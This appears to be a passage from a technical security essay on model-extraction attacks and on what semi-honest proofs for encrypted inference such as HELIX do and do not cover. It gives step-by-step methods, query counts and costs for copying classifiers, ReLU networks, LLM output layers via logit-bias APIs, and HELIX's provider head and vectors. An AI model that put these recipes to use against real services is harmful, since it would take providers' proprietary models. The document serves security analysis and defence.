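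Their method tracks the set of classifiers that agree with every reply so far and generates an input that splits this set well. The older line search of Lowd and Meek measures each weight separately. The number of queries it needs also grows only logarithmically with the required precision, but it was slower in practice. On a breast cancer dataset, it took over 900 queries and left a larger error than the newer method did with 400, though the line search was never meant to produce a precise copy.

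### What this means for a text service

A customer of a text service can't submit made-up vectors, because the service accepts only text. Suppose the provider runs a linear head on top of an encoder and returns only the label. If the encoder is public or for sale, the copier can use it to embed a large file of texts and send the classifier only the useful ones.

In each round of the algorithm that Balcan and Long analysed, the copier fits a classifier to the labels collected so far, then asks for labels only on inputs within a band around the classifier's boundary. The band halves in width every round. The copier still has to look through about $d/e$ unlabelled inputs to find enough inside the band. For the example above, that means embedding 1.5 million texts, which costs a little over $2 at 74 tokens each and text-embedding-3-small's price.

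Reaching an error of 0.001 takes about ten rounds of roughly 1,500 labels each. The copier can send each round as one batch, so the provider may see ten ordinary bulk jobs spread over a week rather than the rapid back-and-forth that "adaptive" suggests.

The money saved is modest. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, 1.5 million labels cost about $150 and 15,000 cost $1.50. The hundredfold reduction matters more if the provider caps the number of queries or looks for unusually heavy users.

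Classifiers with curved boundaries can also be copied with far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues had copied support vector machines of this type by running binary searches for points on the boundary, using one query per step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues searched on the copier's own machine instead. They generated random points, picked the one that the current copy classified with the least confidence, and sent only that point to the service. This took between 5 and about 220 times fewer queries on four datasets. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because its copies were 3 to 4 points less accurate on three of the four datasets. Both methods are adaptive, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over random queries, but it shows that a copier can do most of the adapting offline, without querying the service.

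More informative replies can save more queries than choosing the queries better. To copy a decision tree trained on census data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 queries using labels alone. The attack of Tramèr and colleagues needed 18,323 because it also used the identifier of the leaf that each input reached.

### Where choosing queries doesn't help

Binary search works because the copier can tell from each reply which way to search next. If a filter blocks only scores inside one secret interval of width 0.001, every reply is the same until a test lands in the interval, so the copier needs on the order of 1,000 tests with or without adapting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite results showing that the advantage of active learning can disappear in this way, depending on the particular model. They also found that noise concentrated near the boundary stopped their adaptive attacks,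 while random queries still worked.

Angluin and Kharitonov proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that no efficient method can learn certain classes of function, even from chosen queries, assuming that some standard cryptographic problem, such as inverting RSA encryption, is hard. One of these classes is threshold circuits of constant depth, which are similar to small neural networks. They are made of units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise.

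The result concerns the hardest members of each class, which have cryptographic functions built into them. Training doesn't normally produce such networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, drew the opposite lesson from cryptography. An attacker who picks inputs to a model and studies the outputs is doing what cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so it would be very surprising if networks that weren't designed to withstand them did so. Their attack supports this for small networks.

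### Replies that contain the whole output

A linear map $f(x) = Ax + b$ that returns its full output is much easier to copy. As with the logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues copied, $d+1$ suitable inputs of $d$ numbers each give enough equations to solve for $A$ and $b$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this as their example of a model that is easy to extract, since the copy has no error. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) describes the same weakness as a serious risk for encrypted services that keep only a linear layer on the server.

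The copier can choose all $d+1$ inputs in advance, and adapting them to the replies can't lower that number. After only $d$ queries, there is always some nonzero linear function, with a constant term, that equals zero at every input sent. Adding this function to the map would have changed none of the replies, so the copier can't tell the two maps apart, however it chose the inputs. When $d$ is 1,536, the copier needs 1,537 queries whether or not it adapts. If the replies are rounded, it may need more queries to average out the errors, but it can plan these in advance too.

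### Finding where a unit switches on

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It acts as one linear map until a unit switches on (passing its sum through) or off (returning zero). At a critical point, where a unit's sum is exactly zero, two linear pieces meet and the slope of the output changes. The change depends on that unit's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these changes in an attack that recovers a network layer by layer.

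The copier first looks for critical points along a random line through the input space. Two queries a tiny distance apart give the slope of the output at one place. If the slopes at the two ends of a stretch differ, some unit must switch in between, so the copier halves the stretch and tries again. This is the binary search from the spam filter, and it is why the attack needs adaptive queries. Thirty halvings locate a critical point to within a billionth of the original stretch. Getting that close with random queries would take on the order of a billion tries.

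Next, the copier measures the output's slope in every input direction on both sides of the critical point. Suppose a network has two inputs, and one of its units computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$ and feeds the output with weight 2. The sum inside the ReLU is zero at (2, 1), so the unit has a critical point there. The output's slopes in the two directions might be 7 and −2 on the side where the unit is on, and 5 and 4 on the other. The other units contribute the same slopes on both sides, so subtracting cancels them and leaves 2 and −6. The unit's weights are therefore 1 and −3, up to a common factor. With these weights, the sum is zero at (2, 1) only if the constant is $-(2-3) = 1$.

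The outgoing weight can make up for the size of the common factor, but not for its sign. A unit with weights −1 and 3 and constant −1 has the same critical points as the first one but is on where the first one is off. To find the sign, the copier computes two inputs, one that slightly raises this unit's sum and one that slightly lowers it, while the sums of the other units in the layer stay fixed. The unit is off on the side where the output doesn't change.

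With the first layer known, the copier can calculate what it sends on to the second and repeat the attack there. Several things get harder with depth:

- The search finds critical points from all layers mixed together. The copier runs the first-layer calculation on each of them and keeps the answers that come up more than once, because points from deeper layers give inconsistent results.
- On average, half of the units in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the weights attached to them are invisible there. The copier has to combine partial answers from several critical points of the same unit.
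- Small errors grow. An error of one in a million in the first layer becomes about one in 10,000 in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. The researchers added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits before the attack moves on.

The final layer is linear again, so fixed inputs are enough. On a digit recogniser with 100,480 parameters, the attack took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about $2^{-25}$, or $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which makes the two functionally equivalent for practical purposes. The attack assumes that the copier knows the layer sizes, can send any numbers as inputs and receives outputs computed with 64-bit precision.

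### How far these attacks have come

The 2020 attack took time exponential in the size of the network to work out the signs in the general case. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied their method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units each and about 1.2 million parameters.

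Other attacks work with less informative replies. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack to recover a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels alone, on networks of up to 100,000 parameters. Its running time can grow exponentially, and a later attack by Carlini and others reduced this to polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that result for deeper networks, arguing that units that are on for practically every input almost never show a critical point, and that finding one can take exponentially many queries. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never on, in networks with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units, or about 14,000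 parameters.

For a service that returns long vectors, the most relevant extension is by Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*. Earlier attacks used one output number at a time. If the network returns many, each of them changes slope at the same critical point, and each change is a multiple of the same list of weights. Written as a table with one row per output number, the changes form a matrix of rank one:

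$$\Delta = c\,r^{\mathsf T},$$

where $r$ holds the unit's incoming weights, up to scale, and $c$ describes how strongly the unit affects each output. Every row is therefore another noisy measurement of $r$. Abad and colleagues combine the rows by finding the rank-one matrix closest to the measurements, which costs no extra queries. Their estimates improved most clearly with 32-bit arithmetic. They also tested 16-bit arithmetic, where it is hard to tell whether two nearby inputs lie on the same linear piece.

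Researchers are gradually removing the conditions of the 2020 attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the copier know the layer sizes, and cites work by Asselineau and colleagues on activation functions that aren't piecewise linear. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) studied Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. In the deepest layer of their largest test network, they recovered 51 to 57 units with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. But their attack had access to the target's gradients and internal values, so an API customer couldn't run it.

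These attacks have been demonstrated only on networks much smaller and simpler than a commercial text encoder. Even BERT base has about 90 times as many parameters as the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) judged that the existing attacks don't apply even to its own image models, which are larger than the usual targets and compute with 16-bit numbers. Transformers also contain parts that these attacks can't handle, such as attention, which mixes information between the words of a text.

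The hardest obstacle is probably making small enough changes to the input. Measuring a slope takes two almost identical inputs, but text can't change by less than one character, as from "cat" to "car". An encoder that accepts images allows finer steps, but ordinary image files still limit each colour value to 256 levels.

### Recovering a language model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did recover exact parameters from commercial transformers, by starting from the output layer. They targeted text generators, which turn a prompt $p$ into a hidden state $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers and multiply it by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens that could come next. The hidden size $h$, typically a few thousand, is much smaller than the vocabulary size $l$, typically tens of thousands.

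Every vector of logits is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$. If $h$ were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, all the logit vectors would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and a few replies would reveal this. For a real model, the copier collects more than $h$ logit vectors from random prompts, puts them into a matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the data spread in each independent direction. The first $h$ are large, and the rest are close to zero because only rounding errors remain. In tests on six open models, the position of this drop gave the width $h$ exactly or to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

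The same calculation also recovers the last layer, but only as $W$ times an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. More queries can't remove that uncertainty, because different versions of the model would give identical replies. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to reduce it. Many models scale their hidden states to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid's shape narrows the unknown matrix to a rotation or reflection.

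All of this works with random prompts chosen beforehand. Getting the logits was difficult because OpenAI's API returned only the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities. But the API also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The copier could add a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was most likely without any bias. Suppose the bias is 20, and the API returns log-probabilities of −0.1 for a biased token and −2.6 for the originally most likely token. The biased token's logit is 2.5 higher with the bias, so it is 17.5 lower without it. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary takes one query for every four tokens. The copier can also choose these queries in advance, so the basic attack needs hardly any adaptive queries.

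Adaptive queries become necessary if the API hides the probabilities and returns only the chosen token. The copier then uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. That bias shows how far the token's logit is below that of the token the model would otherwise choose. Simple binary search took 10 queries per logit, and a version that searches on many tokens at once took 3.7, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five log-probabilities. Hiding the probabilities didn't stop the attack, but even the faster search needed about 15 times as many queries per logit.

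Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They found that the models' hidden states had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the widths, for $200 and $800, and didn't publish them at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the full last layer of the cheaper version would have cost $2,000.

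The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions included removing the bias option, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the logits. The dollar figures are therefore out of date, and ada and babbage have been out of service for years.

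An embedding API doesn't return vocabulary scores. It already returns a vector computed from the hidden states, and the provider usually publishes its dimension. The rank calculation could still reveal the model's original output width if the provider widens its vectors with a final linear layer, as Tamber and colleagues did when they expanded 768 numbers to 3,072. The returned vectors would then span only about 768 dimensions, even after each was scaled to length 1. A copier could check this with several thousand ordinary queries.

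### Testing adaptive selection on an encoder

The largest savings described above come from linear classifiers that return labels, and the exact recoveries come from small ReLU networks and the last layer of text generators. Tamber and colleagues did copy commercial text encoders, but they didn't compare adaptive with random selection, so we can't tell from their results how much adaptive selection would have saved. Chandrasekaran and colleagues offer no formula for deep networks, where they consider it very hard to analyse what a single query rules out.

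Choosing queries adaptively may help less with embeddings than with labels. The label for a random input often adds nothing because the copier could have predicted it. A random text sent to an encoder returns a thousand or more numbers, and the copy is unlikely to have predicted them all correctly. But some texts are more useful than others. Of the 8.7 million pairs that Tamber and colleagues collected from Cohere, those after the first 100,000 improved the copy only a little on familiar questions. A copier who could skip those would reach the same score with far fewer queries.

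Even perfect selection wouldn't save much money. If 100,000 well-chosen pairs could replace 8.7 million, the query bill for Cohere's model would fall from $68 to less than a dollar. But the copier would need 87 times fewer queries, which could keep it under a cap that would stop a copier who chose queries less carefully.

A provider can measure the gain on its own encoder, where queries are free. The test needs three copies, all trained from the same open model, with the same loss and the same number of pairs:

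- The first copy trains on texts drawn at random from a large pool.
- The second trains on texts that the tester picks in advance for variety, for example by grouping the pool with an open encoder and taking some from every group.
- The third trains on texts picked in rounds. After each round, the tester trains two versions of the copy that differ only in their random settings, embeds the remaining pool with both, and queries the target on the texts where the two versions disagree most.

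The second copy is needed because well-chosen texts can help even when they aren't chosen adaptively, as they did in Gorbett and Jana's conversions. Only the third copy's lead over the second measures what adapting adds.

The tester should then measure the average cosine similarity between each copy's vectors and the target's on texts outside the pool, and check how often the copy and the target return the same top ten search results. Some of these texts should cover subjects that the pool lacks, since copies tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. Running the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs would show whether any lead persists as the number of pairs grows. Repeating it several times at each size would show whether the lead is larger than the variation between training runs.

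The test is cheap even for an outsider. At 74 tokens per text, 100,000 pairs from text-embedding-3-large cost about $1, and training would cost under $5 by Tamber and colleagues' figures. Five repeats of all three copies would cost about $80, plus the adaptive copy's extra training in each round. If the adaptive copy needed only a fifth as many pairs to match the random one, the provider would have to set its cap five times lower for the same protection.

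## Reading what a semi-honest proof covers

A semi-honest proof covers the messages that the client and provider exchange, but the output the client is allowed to receive may be enough to reconstruct the model. For example, a client who follows all the rules of HELIX, Gorbett and Jana's private-inference protocol, can compute a working copy of the provider's classifier from 1,537 replies.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted outsider

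Suppose the client and the provider both trusted the same outsider. The client would hand over its text and the provider its model, and the outsider would run the model and give the client the embedding. The cryptographer Goldreich describes secure computation as the attempt to replace this outsider with a protocol between parties who don't trust each other. Cryptographers call the outsider's job, including who receives which output, the ideal functionality.

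A protocol is secure if taking part in it gives a party no more information than dealing with a trusted outsider who computes the output would. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains how to prove this. The proof must supply a simulator, a program that receives one party's input and output but none of the messages, and produces a fake record of the run that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. Since the party could run the simulator itself, anything it can work out from the real messages it could also have worked out from its own input and output.

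In symbols, let $x$ be the client's text, $\theta$ the provider's parameters, and $f(x,\theta) = (f_1(x,\theta), f_2(x,\theta))$ the outputs for the client and the provider. For an embedding service, $f_1$ is the embedding and $f_2$ is empty. The client's view of a run of the protocol $\pi$ consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. The protocol protects the provider from a semi-honest client if there is an efficient simulator $S_1$ such that, for all $x$ and $\theta$,

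$$\big(S_1(1^n, x, f_1(x,\theta)),\ f(x,\theta)\big)\ \stackrel{c}{\equiv}\ \big(\text{view}_1^{\pi}(x,\theta,n),\ \text{output}^{\pi}(x,\theta,n)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and $1^n$ is the usual notation for passing $n$ to the simulator. The symbol in the middle means the two sides are computationally indistinguishable. For any efficient test, the probability that it outputs "real" differs between the two sides by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. A second condition, with a simulator for the provider's view, protects the client.

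With homomorphic encryption, the provider's view is easy to simulate. The provider receives the client's text encrypted and doesn't have the key. The simulator doesn't have the text, so it encrypts zeros instead. A provider who could tell the two ciphertexts apart would have broken the encryption.

Simulating the client's view takes more care. The simulator is given the embedding, so it can encrypt it and use the result as the provider's reply. This works only if the real reply contains no information about the model beyond the embedding. Homomorphic encryption adds noise to every ciphertext, and the noise in a reply can depend on the provider's weights. To prove privacy against the client, the provider has to mask that noise.

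The definition puts no limit on what $f_1$ may be. Even a service that sends every client the model's weights meets it. The ideal functionality is then $f_1(x,\theta) = \theta$, so the simulator receives the weights as the client's output and copies them into the fake record. According to Goldreich, secure protocols exist for any two-party computation under a standard cryptographic assumption, provided that a party may quit early, so they exist even for computations that give the model away.

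Before reading the proof, a reviewer should write down the functionality, meaning what the client submits, what it gets back and how many queries it may make. The reviewer can then set aside the cryptography and consider what the client could compute if a trusted third party answered those queries.

### Who chooses the inputs

The definition takes the client's input $x$ as given. Lindell describes semi-honest parties as using the inputs they are given, which makes the correct output well defined. A malicious party can use a different input. Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2015), a set of lecture slides, therefore treats the independence of the parties' inputs as a non-issue in the semi-honest model.

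The definition allows a semi-honest client to send any text, not just the texts a genuine customer would send. The simulation has to work for every $x$, including strings of random letters and texts chosen to copy the model. "Semi-honest" describes only how the client behaves during a run, not the purpose of the run or the source of the text.

The semi-honest assumption about behaviour is also fragile. Lindell points out that some natural protocols can fail completely if a party merely picks its random numbers non-randomly.

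Goldreich's textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2004), which Gorbett and Jana cite for their threat model, also defines an augmented semi-honest party. This party may replace its input before the run and may stop early, but otherwise follows the protocol. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, give a technical reason for allowing the replacement. Without it, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but not against semi-honest ones, although one would expect malicious security to imply semi-honest security.

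For example, the provider has a secret bit $s$, the client has a bit $x$, and the client is supposed to learn $s$ AND $x$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Suppose the protocol has only one step, in which the provider sends $s$ to the client.

A semi-honest client with $x = 0$ should learn nothing about $s$, because its output is 0 whatever $s$ is. It sees $s$ anyway, so the protocol is insecure in the semi-honest model. The protocol counts as secure in the malicious model, because a malicious client with $x = 0$ could have told the trusted outsider that its bit was 1 and received $s$. If a semi-honest client may also replace its input, the protocol is secure in both models.

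The example also allows a simple extraction attack. A client who can choose its input can set $x = 1$ and learn the provider's entire secret in one run, even if the protocol perfectly replaces the outsider.

A real copier needs many runs and may choose each text after seeing the earlier replies. This doesn't invalidate the proof. If the client makes $k$ runs one after another, standard composition results let a simulator produce a fake record of all of them from the pairs

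$$(x_1, f_1(x_1,\theta)),\ \ldots,\ (x_k, f_1(x_k,\theta)).$$

The client therefore learns no more than it could work out from $k$ inputs and their outputs, which is the same information a customer gets from $k$ queries to an ordinary API. Choosing the inputs adaptively can make these pairs more useful to a copier, as binary search does with labels, but it doesn't change the guarantee. A cap on $k$ would protect the provider. The cap is part of the functionality, because an outsider who stops after answering 1,000 requests performs a different task from one who answers without limit.

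### How HELIX works

HELIX is for a client that has its own encoder and wants to use a provider's classifier. A hospital, for instance, might want a software company's model to sort clinical notes without letting the company read them. The provider has an encoder $g_A$ and a linear head that turns a vector $z$ into class scores $zV + c$. The client has an encoder $g_B$, whose vectors the head can't use directly.

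Gorbett and Jana presented HELIX in the March 2026 version of their paper. They dropped the privacy framing from the later version, *Ventriloquist LLMs*. Its abstract describes a study of how well a linear map can connect one model to another and doesn't mention encryption. If a vendor cites the paper to support a privacy claim, a reviewer should check which version the vendor means.

The first phase, alignment, produces a map from the client's vectors to the provider's. Both parties embed the same $N$ public texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The client puts its vectors into a matrix $Z_B$ with one row per text, and the provider does the same in $Z_A$. The client encrypts $Z_B$ and sends it. The provider combines it with the unencrypted $Z_A$ and returns the product $Z_B^{\mathsf T} Z_A$, still in encrypted form. The client decrypts the product and computes

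$$W = (Z_B^{\mathsf T} Z_B + \lambda I)^{-1} Z_B^{\mathsf T} Z_A.$$

This is ridge regression, a version of least squares in which the constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. The client also needs a constant vector $b$ so that $g_B(x)W + b$ is close to the provider's vector $g_A(x)$.

In the second phase, inference, the client embeds a private text, converts the vector with $W$ and $b$, encrypts the result and sends it. The provider applies $V$ and $c$ to the ciphertext and returns the encrypted scores, which the client decrypts. One listing in the paper's appendix has the provider hold and apply the map, but in the rest of the description the client does this.

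HELIX is fast because only the head runs under encryption. Gorbett and Jana report that a query takes less than a second and uses less than a megabyte of traffic. They list times of 18 seconds to more than a minute for systems that run a whole BERT model under encryption, and one of these, BOLT, exchanges almost 26 gigabytes per query. The figures aren't directly comparable because those systems also hide the encoder's computation, while HELIX avoids that work by having the client run its own encoder.

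The guarantees protect the client more than the provider. The provider sees only ciphertexts, so it learns nothing about the client's texts, vectors or encoder as long as the encryption holds. The provider is promised only that the client never receives $V$ and $c$ "in plaintext". This is much weaker than the simulation guarantee, because it doesn't prevent the client from computing them. In their own comparison of 13 systems, Gorbett and Jana mark the provider's model as protected in nine and as unprotected or out of scope in HELIX, and they call better protection for it an open challenge. Their list of security goals includes confidentiality for the client's encoder but not for the provider's.

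They also put model extraction and other adaptive attacks out of scope. They describe their semi-honest model as assuming that the client makes "honest inference queries" and doesn't try to extract the model adaptively. The standard definition has no category of honest queries, so this is an extra assumption about customers. They come closer to the standard definition in the appendix, where they remark that the guarantees apply to each run separately and don't prevent a client from drawing conclusions from unlimited adaptive queries. But copying the head requires neither adaptive nor unlimited queries.

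### Solving for the provider's head

Gorbett and Jana don't calculate how many queries a copier would need, but the number follows from their equations. If $z = g_B(x)$ is the client's vector for a text, the scores it receives are

$$y = (zW + b)V + c = zM + m, \qquad M = WV, \quad m = bV + c.$$

To the client, the whole service is one linear map from the client's vectors to the scores. If those vectors have $d$ numbers, the client can solve for the map from $d+1$ replies, as with any linear map that returns its full output. The vectors must be in general position, meaning the equations are independent.

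Suppose the client's vectors have two numbers and the service returns one score. The client sends three texts and receives these replies:

| Client's vector | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3 |

If the two weights are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the constant is $m$, the replies give $a_1 + m = 5$, $a_2 + m = 1$ and $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 + m = 3$. The only solution is $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = -1$ and $m = 2$. For a new text with the vector (0.8, 0.6), the client can now calculate the score itself as $2.4 - 0.6 + 2 = 3.8$.

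OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers, so a client who uses it needs 1,537 texts. At less than a second per query, this takes under 26 minutes. Embedding the texts costs about a quarter of a cent if they average 74 tokens, as in the experiments of Tamber and colleagues. The number of classes doesn't change how many texts the client needs, because each extra class adds as many scores as unknown numbers. With four news topics, the client has 6,148 unknown numbers and receives 6,148 scores.

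In practice, the client would send somewhat more queries, because CKKS, the encryption scheme that HELIX uses, computes with approximate numbers and gives every score a small error. Solving the equations can magnify these errors in directions where the client's vectors hardly vary. A least-squares fit to a few thousand texts would average out much of the error, and the error left in those directions has little effect on similar texts later. If the client's vectors occupy fewer than 1,536 dimensions, fewer queries are enough.

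The texts can all be ordinary queries that the client didn't choose for this purpose. A hospital that has classified 1,537 varied clinical notes for its own use probably already has all the equations it needs, and can solve them whenever it wants to stop paying. Those queries were honest in Gorbett and Jana's sense, and solving the equations is semi-honest too, because a semi-honest party computes whatever it can from what it has received.

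The copy reproduces the service for all of the client's texts, up to numerical error. Whether it also contains the provider's original parameters depends on the lengths of the vectors:

- If the provider's vectors are longer than the client's, say 3,072 numbers against 1,536, the converted vectors fill at most a 1,536-dimensional slice of the provider's space. The client learns how the head behaves on that slice and nothing about the rest, but it never needs the rest for its own texts.
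- If the provider's vectors are no longer than the client's, the converted vectors usually reach the whole space. The client knows $W$ and $b$, so it can solve for $V$ and $c$ themselves. With the 1,024 numbers of Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 on the provider's side, 1,025 replies are enough.

A client could also skip the texts and encrypt vectors of its own design. A vector of zeros returns $c$. A vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns the first row of $V$ plus $c$, and moving the 1 to each later position returns the other rows in the same way. For a provider with 3,072-number vectors, 3,073 such queries recover the whole head, including the part that the client's texts can't reveal. The provider can't detect these queries because it sees only ciphertexts.

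Whether these queries deviate from the protocol depends on how the functionality defines the client's input. If the input is a text, the client has deviated, because no text would produce such a vector. If the input is a vector, the client has only chosen an unusual one. HELIX's description allows both readings.

The attack does not contradict a simulation proof. The client solved its equations using only its own inputs and outputs, and it would have had the same equations if a trusted third party had applied the head, so even perfect cryptography would not prevent the attack. The guarantee does not cover extraction because the ideal functionality itself gives the client the full scores of a linear function as often as it asks. Assuming that clients are semi-honest does not rule out extraction either.

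The same reasoning applies to a proposed fix. Zhang and colleagues designed a service in which the client runs a public language model and the server keeps only the small fine-tuning matrices that adapt the model to a subject such as law. To stop clients from computing these matrices, they introduced a Private Linear Layer, which transforms the server's layer without changing what it does. They argue that extraction then becomes as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. But if the client ends up with the exact outputs of a linear function, $d+1$ of them determine that function, whatever the server does internally. A transformation can hide how the server stores its weights, but it can't hide the function unless it changes what the client receives, for example by adding noise.

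### What the alignment phase reveals

The client finishes the first phase with $W$ and $b$, which it can combine with its own encoder to approximate the provider's encoder on any text. A copier can fit the same kind of linear conversion to pairs bought from an open API, but in HELIX the client gets it by following the protocol.

Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that $W$ reveals the length of the provider's vectors and some of their geometry, and that it could help an attacker who also sends many queries. They tested for a different leak. A provider might add private examples to the public texts to improve the map, and they checked whether someone could tell from $W$ if a particular example was among them. They fitted 200 maps, half with a certain film-review sentence and half without, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier was right 53 percent of the time, with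 a spread of 11 points, so it did no better than guessing. The test covered one sentence and concerns the provider's data, so it has no bearing on whether the client can copy the encoder.

With few enough texts, the client gets the provider's exact vectors. It receives the product $C = Z_B^{\mathsf T} Z_A$ and already knows $Z_B$. If the number of texts equals the length of the client's vectors and $Z_B$ is invertible, then

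$$Z_A = (Z_B^{\mathsf T})^{-1} C.$$

For example, let the client's vectors for two texts be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the provider's (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The product is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The client divides the second row by 0.8 and gets (0, 1), the provider's vector for the second text. It subtracts 0.6 times that vector from the first row and gets (0.8, 0.6), the vector for the first text. A client with 1,536-number vectors can do this for a batch of up to 1,536 texts, as long as none of the client's vectors is a weighted sum of the others.

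Larger batches hide the individual vectors. In one of Gorbett and Jana's tests, the public set had 100,000 Wikipedia texts. The client would then receive 1,536 different mixtures of 100,000 vectors, which aren't enough to separate them. The protection therefore depends on the size of the batch, and several details of the protocol can undo it:

- Gorbett and Jana propose adding up the product over small batches so that neither side reveals its raw vectors. This protects the provider only if it finishes adding before it replies. A client who sees the total for each batch of 1,536 texts or fewer can solve for every vector.
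- If the parties repeat the alignment with one text removed, the client can subtract one product from the other. What is left is a matrix in which every row is the provider's vector for that text, multiplied by one number from the client's vector. The client divides by that number, and the size of the batch doesn't matter.
- To calculate $b$, the client needs the average of the provider's vectors. One option in the paper is an extra encrypted transmission of $Z_A$ itself. The client holds the key, so it would simply receive all the provider's vectors. With the 100,000 Wikipedia texts, that would be as many pairs as Tamber and colleagues used for their cheapest copies.

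One might hope to repair the protocol by hiding $C$ and giving the client only $W$, but that would change nothing. The client knows $Z_B$ and $\lambda$, so it can recover the product from the map:

$$C = (Z_B^{\mathsf T} Z_B + \lambda I)\,W.$$

Under the semi-honest definition, a simulator that receives $W$ as the client's output can compute $C$ and encrypt it. The decrypted message reveals nothing beyond that output, so a proof could be correct even though the client obtains exact vectors. To prevent this, the provider would have to require large batches, refuse to repeat the alignment on overlapping sets, or withhold the map from the client.

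Large batches don't protect against an augmented semi-honest client, which may replace its input. In the first phase, that input is the matrix $Z_B$. The client can choose 1,536 of the 100,000 texts, give each a row with a single 1 in a different place, and fill all the other rows with zeros. The product is then a list of the provider's vectors for the chosen texts. The provider can't tell because the matrix arrives encrypted. If the provider agreed to repeat the phase, 66 runs would yield the vectors for all 100,000 texts. A client that has to use its real embeddings can't do this, so a reviewer needs to know which version of "semi-honest" a proof uses.

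### Returning only the top class

Gorbett and Jana suggest that the provider could find the highest-scoring class under encryption and return only its name. They didn't build this, but they point to two earlier systems, Phoenix and NEXUS, that can do it. They fairly describe the change as reducing what each reply reveals without stopping all leakage under adaptive querying.

This is the right kind of fix because it changes the functionality, so the client no longer gets equations to solve. With four classes, a reply carries at most two bits instead of four precise scores. Whether the client chooses its queries adaptively mattered little before the fix, but it matters now. For a two-class head on 1,536-number vectors, adapting cuts the number of labels needed about a hundredfold, to some 15,000, which would take a little over four hours to collect at one query per second. A provider who adopts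 the fix still needs to limit queries, and needs to take adaptive clients into account.

The fix also makes HELIX slower. HELIX is fast partly because its encrypted computation is just a multiplication by known weights and an addition. Comparing encrypted scores takes more complicated operations, and Gorbett and Jana have no timings for a version that includes them.

Honest clients would lose information too. Gorbett and Jana also tested whether a client can use the scores to recognise texts unlike anything the head was trained on. Their method calculates confidence from all the scores, so a client who receives only a class name can't use it. The provider could compute a warning under encryption and return that too, but each extra output gives a copier more information.

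Hiding the scores also doesn't limit what the client learns during the alignment phase. The client already has the map $W$ before it sends its first private text, and if the batch is small enough, it has the provider's exact vectors too.

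## Weighing the reasons given for leaving extraction out

Gorbett and Jana left model extraction out of HELIX's threat model, and designers of encrypted inference commonly make similar exclusions. Some give reasons, and others follow earlier papers. Several of the reasons are good reasons to ignore clients who tamper with messages, but much weaker reasons to ignore a client who sends valid queries and trains on the replies.

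### What the papers promise

In *HE-MAN*, Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023) present tools for running neural networks on encrypted inputs. They argue that providers need such tools to protect their intellectual property, and they envision a provider who earns a reward for each query. They assume that both parties are semi-honest. They conclude that no weights can leak, since the client never receives the model, and end the discussion by declaring extraction "out of scope". The messages may indeed leak no weights, but a client can use the replies to train a copy and stop paying. They do analyze the messages carefully, and even point out that the encryption settings in one version reveal the maximum number of multiplications in the model.

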